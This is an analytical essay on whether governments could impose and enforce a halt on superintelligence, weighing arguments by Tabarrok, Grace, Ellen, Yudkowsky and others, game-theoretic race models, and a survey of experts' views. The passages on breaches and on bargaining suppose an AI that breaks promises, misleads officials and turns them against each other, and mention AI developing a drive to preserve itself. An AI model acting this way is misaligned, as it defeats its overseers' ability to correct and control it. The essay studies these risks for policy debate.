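Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, argued in 2024 that safety advocates expect governments to do things that governments' incentives rule out. Applied to a halt, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments respond to voters, organised interests and their own military needs.
2. These give a government little reason to protect the whole world from a danger that lies years ahead.
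3. They give it strong reasons to develop powerful AI for its own purposes.
4. So governments will not impose a halt for the sake of safety, and giving them more control over AI may make it more dangerous.

Tabarrok argued that advocates notice the bad incentives of AI companies and then turn to governments without examining governments' incentives as closely. Even if companies put the world at risk, it doesn't follow that officials would do better. This charge applies regardless of why alignment is hard.

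Kokotajlo was among those who disagreed. An obvious answer to Tabarrok is that governments have to be compared with the alternative. Someone who expects companies to kill everyone by default needs a government only to make extinction somewhat less likely, not to be wise. This is a good reason to try governance, but it doesn't show that governments will cooperate. Kokotajlo's later work is compatible with much of Tabarrok's argument, since his group did not expect governments to adopt Plan A.

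The premise about distant dangers is the easiest to attack, because if the pessimists are right, superintelligence could kill the current voters and ministers of every country within a few years. It would also take power away from governments, which are very reluctant to lose it. One forum commenter used this reluctance to explain why officials kept funding gain-of-function research. In the commenter's view, Covid was terrible for people but left states stronger relative to everyone else, so research that might cause another pandemic may not look very threatening to a state. The commenter expected governments to react to AI, but wasn't sure whether the reaction would be helpful, harmful or random.

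Officials get blamed for approving harmful drugs but usually not for blocking useful ones. This is a common complaint about regulators, but the same incentive also favours a halt. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. So governments can give up something valuable out of caution, even excessive caution. But strep vaccines offered no military advantage, and a country that did without them did not fall behind a rival. Tabarrok's argument remains strong where a technology promises military power, as superintelligence does.

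His warning that government control could make AI more dangerous deserves more attention than supporters of a halt usually give it. A government that abandoned Scher and colleagues' treaty would already know where to find the chips and researchers it needed to build a superintelligence itself. The treaty would therefore have to outlast the politicians who signed it, and their successors could have worse incentives.

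### Is it easier to refrain than to invent?

Supporters of a halt answer that it is easier not to build a machine than to build it safely. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, though no treaty was needed to prevent it. If superintelligence would kill whoever built it, spreading accurate information might be nearly enough to stop people from building it. She adds that clumsy rules could also help, because regulators often slow industries down without intending to or understanding them, though they need to understand an industry well to make it thrive.

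She also thinks the economic pressure to develop new technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. If such a valuable drug went undeveloped for eleven years when nobody was trying to delay it, a deliberate effort to delay AI might achieve quite a lot.

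These are good reasons to think that people could slow AI down, but a halt requires every group that could build superintelligence to hold back. People agree about sand, whereas many capable engineers believe they could build superintelligence safely and become very rich. If ten groups could build it, and each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60%. With fifty groups, it is about 8%. Laws and inspections could raise each group's chance of holding back, but the halt would then depend on governments doing something difficult, so it would no longer help much that doing nothing is easy.

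Clumsy rules would hold back alignment research along with other AI work, and a secret project could ignore them. The history of treaties shows that rival states can sometimes give up weapons they want, but not that they can do so for decades without a serious lapse.

### Bargaining with people and with machines

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that safe AGI may be impossible, says that aligning an AI is itself a coordination problem, and a harder one than getting people to stop AI. Ellen was replying to a friend in technical AI safety who could not see how people would coordinate to stop AI without a world government and mass surveillance.

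Economists call it a principal–agent problem when one party relies on another whose aims may differ from its own. Companies that sell harmful products and governments that start arms races already create such problems. Ellen doubts that adding a far more powerful and alien agent would solve any of them. People have similar bodies and needs, share an evolutionary history and depend on one another. Machines could modify themselves and connect to new hardware, would exchange information much faster than people, and might need conditions in which people cannot live. Ellen finds it strange to have no hope of getting a few companies to stop, yet expect the same quarrelling people to control a population of such machines.

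This is a good argument against plans to control hostile AI systems from outside. It is weaker against alignment, which aims to make a machine that already wants what people want, so that nobody has to bargain with it. Ellen thinks alignment will fail for separate reasons, but someone who rejects them has little reason to accept the comparison. Similar bodies and shared needs also don't guarantee agreement, as the history of war shows.

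Bargaining with an AI may not be hopeless either. The commenter who hoped for AI systems that cannot lie thought people could make deals with one and get enough work from it to solve alignment before it became dangerous. That might be possible while people still controlled something the system needed. A superintelligence that could take whatever it wanted would have no such reason to keep a promise. The United States and China will each have something the other wants for as long as neither can defeat the other. Ellen's comparison is therefore most convincing for systems that are too powerful to stop.

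### Breaches and repairs

A treaty can also survive mistakes. If inspectors catch a member cheating, the other members can close the site and tighten the rules, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure of alignment would leave no chance to try again.

Human institutions can repair much of the damage done to them. In the Second World War, Germany forged large numbers of British banknotes in Operation Bernhard. The commenter who thought governments were easy to topple saw this as an example of how an enemy could destroy an economy by flooding it with fake money. Another commenter answered that Britain could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued notes that were harder to forge. The rules of the monetary system are made by people, who can change them in an emergency.

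But members can repair a breach only if they find it in time. Suppose a secret project needs 18 months to build a superintelligence, inspectors take 12 months to find it, and governments take another three to shut it down. They stop it with three months to spare. If better algorithms cut the project's time to 12 months, it finishes before governments can shut it down. A halt may give people many more chances than alignment does, but they can't repair a breach that has already produced a misaligned superintelligence.

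A capable AI might also attack the people making the repairs. The commenter who brought up the banknotes imagined a chess program that gets its full computing power only while its most important pieces are close together. An opponent who knew this would scatter those pieces to make the program play worse. Governments similarly rely on officials, advisers and voters to think, and a clever AI could mislead these people or turn them against each other. This is a reason to rely on governments only before such an AI exists, and so to prefer an early halt to Plan A, which would let models match top human experts first.

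### The opposite combination

For years, many people in AI safety took the opposite position, working hard on alignment and regarding coordination as hopeless. In Grace's caricature of the conversations she used to hear, some people set out to design a godlike AI that will save the world, then give up after fifteen years because it is too hard. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous kind of AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and they aren't delusional.

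Grace's strongest complaint, about "different standards of ambition", is the double-standard charge in reverse. She says people met huge technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated ordinary political ones as final. If Yudkowsky had taken the same attitude to alignment, she writes, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. Grace was only tentatively in favour of slowing AI down, and mainly wanted people to think about it before dismissing it.

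Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who expected that attempts to slow AI through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology. He also feared that such attempts would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many already take the risk seriously, so asking for caution need not be hostile.

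She also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that if the leading AI developers all held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He has since changed his mind about whether such a halt is worth campaigning for, but he still thinks it would have to be that broad.

By 2024, people in the field disagreed about whether they had relied on policy too little or too much. The mistakes that interviewees named in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) included ignoring policy as a route to safety and campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

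Despair about coordination often rests on the assumption that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, which Grace doubts, as Carlsmith later did. In her simplified game, building costs one unit. If anybody builds, there is some chance that everyone loses ten units. If they survive, a side that built alone takes ten units from the other. She works through a 50% chance of doom, and the same arithmetic gives these results for other chances:

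| Chance that building kills everyone | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

The payoffs are invented, but in this game pessimism about alignment makes a treaty easier to reach if leaders share that pessimism. MIRI's research leadership puts the danger above 90% without aggressive action by governments, and two leaders who agreed with that estimate would have no reason to race. The two parts of MIRI's position therefore support each other. The opposite position is also coherent, because a leader who thinks alignment will probably succeed has more to gain from racing.

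Racing can be a mistake even when the danger is much smaller. In one version of a more elaborate model, Grace gives an unaligned AI a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is already racing, and a player who puts all their effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. Focusing entirely on safety is still the player's best choice, because half of the safety work also protects whatever the rival builds. This result depends on the rival using that work, and Grace warns that her models probably aren't very good. They do show that a rival's decision to race isn't enough on its own to make racing the best response.

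People who expect alignment to succeed but coordination to fail also have a common-cause problem, since competition between companies can undermine both. Suppose researchers find an alignment method that works but adds a year to development. A company that expects its rivals to skip the method will be tempted to skip it too, and without coordination nobody can prevent this. So the position makes sense only if aligned AI is nearly as quick and cheap to build as unaligned AI, or if the first company to succeed can stop all the others.

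Even then, somebody would control the aligned AI. One forum commenter thought that either a complete technical solution or a truly competent world government would mostly be enough on its own. Someone pointed out in reply that with only the technical solution, everyone would depend on whoever was in charge to turn down almost unlimited power. The commenter was willing to trust AI researchers with that power, which requires at least as much faith in how people will behave as relying on a treaty does.

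One researcher was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate on certain problems with AI. Another asked why they couldn't also coordinate to delay AI until someone had solved alignment, in which case there would be no hurry to solve it. The second researcher thought coordination would most likely fail, so they wanted people to work on both problems.

Some of these disagreements may come from how well people know each field. In another forum discussion, a researcher noticed that people working on governance seemed unaware of how pessimistic technical researchers had become. These technical researchers suspected that no feasible amount of spending would produce an AI that was both safe and competitive, and that the world would eventually need to coordinate to slow down or stop. People see the obstacles in their own field every day and may underestimate those in someone else's. This could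 partly explain why MIRI found new hope in politics after two decades of alignment research, but that is a guess, and MIRI could still be right about politics.

### What surveys have measured

No one appears to have published a survey in which the same people estimated both how likely researchers are to solve alignment and how likely governments are to stop superintelligence. As a result, nobody knows how common it is to doubt alignment but trust governance, or whether people who doubt alignment usually doubt governments too.

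The closest evidence is a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 and chose when developers should build AGI, defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated and wanted AGI sooner. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and favoured more caution.

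People who thought developers should build AGI soon rated the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build it rated it 1.8. Doubts about controlling AI therefore tend to go with wanting AGI later or never. But none of the nine statements is about whether governments would agree to a halt or could enforce one, so the survey can't distinguish someone who wanted a ban but considered it hopeless from someone who wanted a ban and expected one next year.

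The sample is also a poor guide to what technical pessimists think. About one person in ten replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to reply. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and the published averages for this group appear to come from seven people.

Larger surveys of the field have had other purposes. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio surveyed about 375 alignment researchers and effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to compare the two communities, including their demographics, personalities and opinions. A difference between the communities' averages could not show whether the same people doubt alignment and trust governments. *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of leading people in the field, grew partly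 out of disagreements about how the field spends its resources, but someone could want to spend more on governance and still expect it to fail.

To check whether people's views are consistent, a survey would have to ask each person how likely they think it is that researchers will solve alignment at the present pace, that governments will agree to a halt, and that researchers would solve alignment during one. It would also have to ask why, because two people could both give alignment a 5% chance, one because the problem looks too hard and the other because companies are reckless. Only the second would have much reason to expect governments to fail as well.
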